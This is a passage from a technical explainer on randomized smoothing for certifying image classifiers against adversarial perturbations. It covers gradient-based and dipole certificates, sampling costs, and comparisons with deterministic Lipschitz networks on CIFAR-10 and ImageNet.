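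| Probability p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 168% |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 51% |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 28% |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 11% |

The gain is small for confident predictions because a zero gradient requires errors on only two opposite sides of x. At best, half of the error probability moves to the side away from the attack. This has about the same effect as halving 1 − p, which changes Φ⁻¹ little when 1 − p is already small. Levine and colleagues prove that their radius is the largest that can be certified from p and G alone.

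In the one-pixel example, the gradient certificate is exact because the base classifier is a slab. In the ball example, the certificate is 2.58σ, while the true radius is 35.7σ. The gradient is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish errors on two sides from errors in every direction.

The curvature limit also means that smoothed classifiers cannot approximate some Lipschitz functions, because p cannot bend sharply. GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set.

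### Other norms and higher derivatives

The gradient is more useful for perturbations measured in norms other than the 2-norm. The region certified from p alone is a Euclidean ball. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region certified from p and the gradient is convex and extends least far directly against the gradient, so that direction determines the 2-norm radius. A 1-norm perturbation does the most damage when it changes a single pixel. The direction of such a change is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the region extends much further in that direction.

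The linear classifier with 784 equal weights is an extreme case. Its boundary is 1.8 away in the 2-norm and 50 away in the 1-norm. Smoothing certifies a radius of 1.8 in both norms from p alone. Adding the exact gradient extends the certified region to the entire half-space on the correct side, which raises the 1-norm certificate to 50. The 2-norm certificate stays at 1.8 because it was already exact.

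Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on Cohen's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Certified accuracy rose substantially in the 1-norm and for 2-norm perturbations confined to the red channel, but only marginally for unrestricted 2-norm perturbations. The infinity-norm gain on CIFAR-10 was small. Smoothing with uniform noise still gave better 1-norm results, though it does poorly in the 2-norm.

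They also prove that the Taylor series of p around any point converges to p everywhere. All the derivatives at x together therefore determine the whole function and the exact region where p exceeds one half. This asymptotic optimality result assumes that the classifier abstains wherever no class has a probability above one half.

The result limits the scope of several impossibility theorems from 2020, under which an accurate smoothed classifier can have certified infinity-norm radii only of order 1/√d. Those theorems apply to certificates computed from p alone, and Mohapatra and colleagues point out that they cannot extend to certificates that use all derivatives. In the ball example, the second derivatives would show that p curves downwards equally in every direction. But the Hessian for an ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion distinct entries, and nobody can compute even the gradient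 of p exactly for a deep network.

### What estimating the gradient costs

Averaging the network's own gradients over noisy copies of the input is unreliable. Levine and colleagues describe a function whose slope in one direction is 2N for a fraction 1/(2N) of the noise and zero otherwise. The average slope is 1, but all N samples miss the steep part about 61% of the time. CLEVER's samples missed Goodfellow's narrow ramps in the same way. In standard smoothing, the base classifier returns only a label, so it has no useful gradient.

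Alternatively, we can use the formula for ∇p(x) to estimate the gradient from labels alone, by averaging the vectors ε f(x + ε)/σ² over samples of ε. Each nonzero vector has length about √d/σ, while the gradient's length is at most 0.4/σ. Most of each vector is therefore noise, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

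The 2-norm certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes fewer samples to estimate. The dot product of two independent estimates of the gradient has a mean equal to the gradient's squared length, because their errors are unrelated. Levine and colleagues pair the samples and average the pairs' dot products, which still requires a number of samples proportional to d. Mohapatra and colleagues average each half of the samples and take the dot product of the two averages. This combines every sample in one half with every sample in the other, and reduces the number needed to the order of √d.

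The infinity-norm certificate requires the gradient's 1-norm, and their estimator for it still scales with d. On CIFAR-10, they used 4 million samples per image for this certificate, compared with 200,000 for the other norms.

Estimating the gradient can make the certificate smaller. The bounds on p and G must both hold, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability, which loosens the bound on p. Levine and colleagues saw no significant gain from their second-order certificate on MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels when they used fewer than 10 million samples.

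They therefore developed dipole smoothing, which classifies both x + ε and x − ε. If both copies are misclassified, the two errors lie on opposite sides of x, so no single step can move closer to both. The certificate depends on the share of pairs in which both copies are correct and the share in which only the first is. Estimating these shares takes no more samples for large images than for small ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and a million samples, the gains were modest and occurred mostly on images with small radii. The extra estimation error sometimes reduced radii that were already large, typically by less than 1%.

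### Statistical and deterministic guarantees

Ordinary smoothing also has to estimate p. A small first batch of noisy copies identifies the likely top class. A second, larger batch gives a lower confidence bound on that class's probability, and this bound replaces p_A in the formula. The usual failure probability is 0.001 per image, so about ten bounds may be too high among 10,000 images. If the classifier assigns 99% of 100,000 samples to the top class, the radius in the example falls from 1.16 to about 1.14.

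The number of samples also caps the radius. If all N copies receive the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/N). For 100,000 samples this is 0.99993, and the largest possible radius is 3.81σ. Ten times as many samples raise it only to 4.35σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares smoothing methods on MNIST. With σ = 0.25, eight of them certify between 69.0% and 96.9% of images at radius 0.75, and none certifies any image at radius 1. At this noise level, a radius of 1 would require about 218,000 samples, all with the same label. More noise raises the cap but makes the image harder to recognise.

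Training can increase the share of correct votes. Salman and colleagues looked for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed inputs. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certificates. On ImageNet, their method raised certified accuracy over Cohen's from 49% to 56% at radius 127/255 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.

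An image certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller radius, which allows a comparison with LipNeXt at the two radii Hu and colleagues used in 2026.

| ImageNet classifier | Guarantee | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | statistical | at least 56% | at least 28% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | deterministic | 41.2% | 22.4% |

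Both rows combine classifiers trained for different radii. The seven-year-old smoothed networks certify more images at both radii, even though their percentages are only lower bounds. LipNeXt needs one forward pass per image, and its certificates have no failure probability if the computed Lipschitz bound is valid. Levine and colleagues' ImageNet experiments used between 100,000 and a million passes per image.

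Brau and colleagues see this computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the two obstacles to using smoothing in practice. Predicting a class without a certificate also takes repeated sampling, and the smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close.

Recent smoothing methods require more computation per pass. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before an existing ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy labels the result. The smoothing proof places no condition on the base classifier, so the denoiser and the existing classifier can together serve as the base classifier. Denoising each noisy copy five times and taking a vote raised certified accuracy at radius zero over denoising it once, but it takes five times as much computation per sample.
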